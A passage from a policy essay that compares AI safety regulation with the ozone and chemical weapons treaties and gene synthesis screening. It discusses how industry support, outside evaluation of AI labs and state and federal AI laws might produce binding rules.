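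Sacks would instead leave safety to the companies. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". His approach avoids regulatory capture because there would be no regulation, but it leaves every careful developer exposed to a careless one. Karpf is as suspicious of Amodei as Sacks is, but thinks the worst arrangement available is a handful of unregulated companies racing for investors' money. If Karpf is right, somebody other than the proposer should rewrite a self-interested proposal.

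### The order that worked, and where each case could have stalled

In the ozone and chemical weapons cases, restraint had proved practical before governments made it compulsory. American companies had already taken CFCs out of spray cans, and trial inspections had shown that outsiders could inspect a factory without exposing its trade secrets. A threat then gave each industry a reason to negotiate. DuPont faced a court deadline that could have led to strict rules in America alone, and the chemical companies risked having diplomats write a treaty without them. Leading companies backed a common rule, and governments passed one while that support lasted. Trade limits and, for ozone, funding brought in the reluctant countries. The ozone limits became strict only after these steps.

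DuPont's support came at a lucky time. If the environmentalists had not sued in 1984, DuPont, the largest producer, might have waited for better evidence and opposed the 1987 talks. The ozone treaty could have stalled again in 1990, because China and India had little reason to give up cheap refrigeration without the fund. The chemical weapons treaty could have failed in the Senate in 1997, where the exporters' warning carried more weight than the diplomats' arguments. Both treaties also needed a first version that companies could accept. A complete ban on CFCs in 1987 would probably have lost DuPont's support, and the weaker version was worth having only because members could tighten it quickly.

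Gene synthesis has had the demonstration since 2009 but still lacks the threat. That could come from a large buyer, as it nearly did from the American government in 2025, or from a European law covering every supplier that sells in Europe. Campaigners might achieve more by working on either of these than by trying to persuade the consortium's members, who already agree with them.

AI companies were already publishing safety frameworks and reports when California and New York wrote them into law. Outside evaluation is at an earlier stage, with trial inspections only now taking place at Anthropic and OpenAI. A law that fixed evaluators' access today would have to guess at some of the details. Legislators could instead require outside evaluation now and let an agency write the procedures as METR and others learn what they need. An outside power to stop a training run is the least tested, because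 nobody outside a company has yet tried to stop one.

The prospect of stricter and conflicting state laws keeps developers interested in a federal law. If Congress preempts the state laws before the federal rules have any force, the companies will have what they wanted and no reason to support the federal rules. In September the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium and described safety as the companies' responsibility, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but as Parekh notes, a bill will still need the president's signature. Until a bill is signed, the states can keep legislating, and each new state law gives developers another reason to want a federal one.
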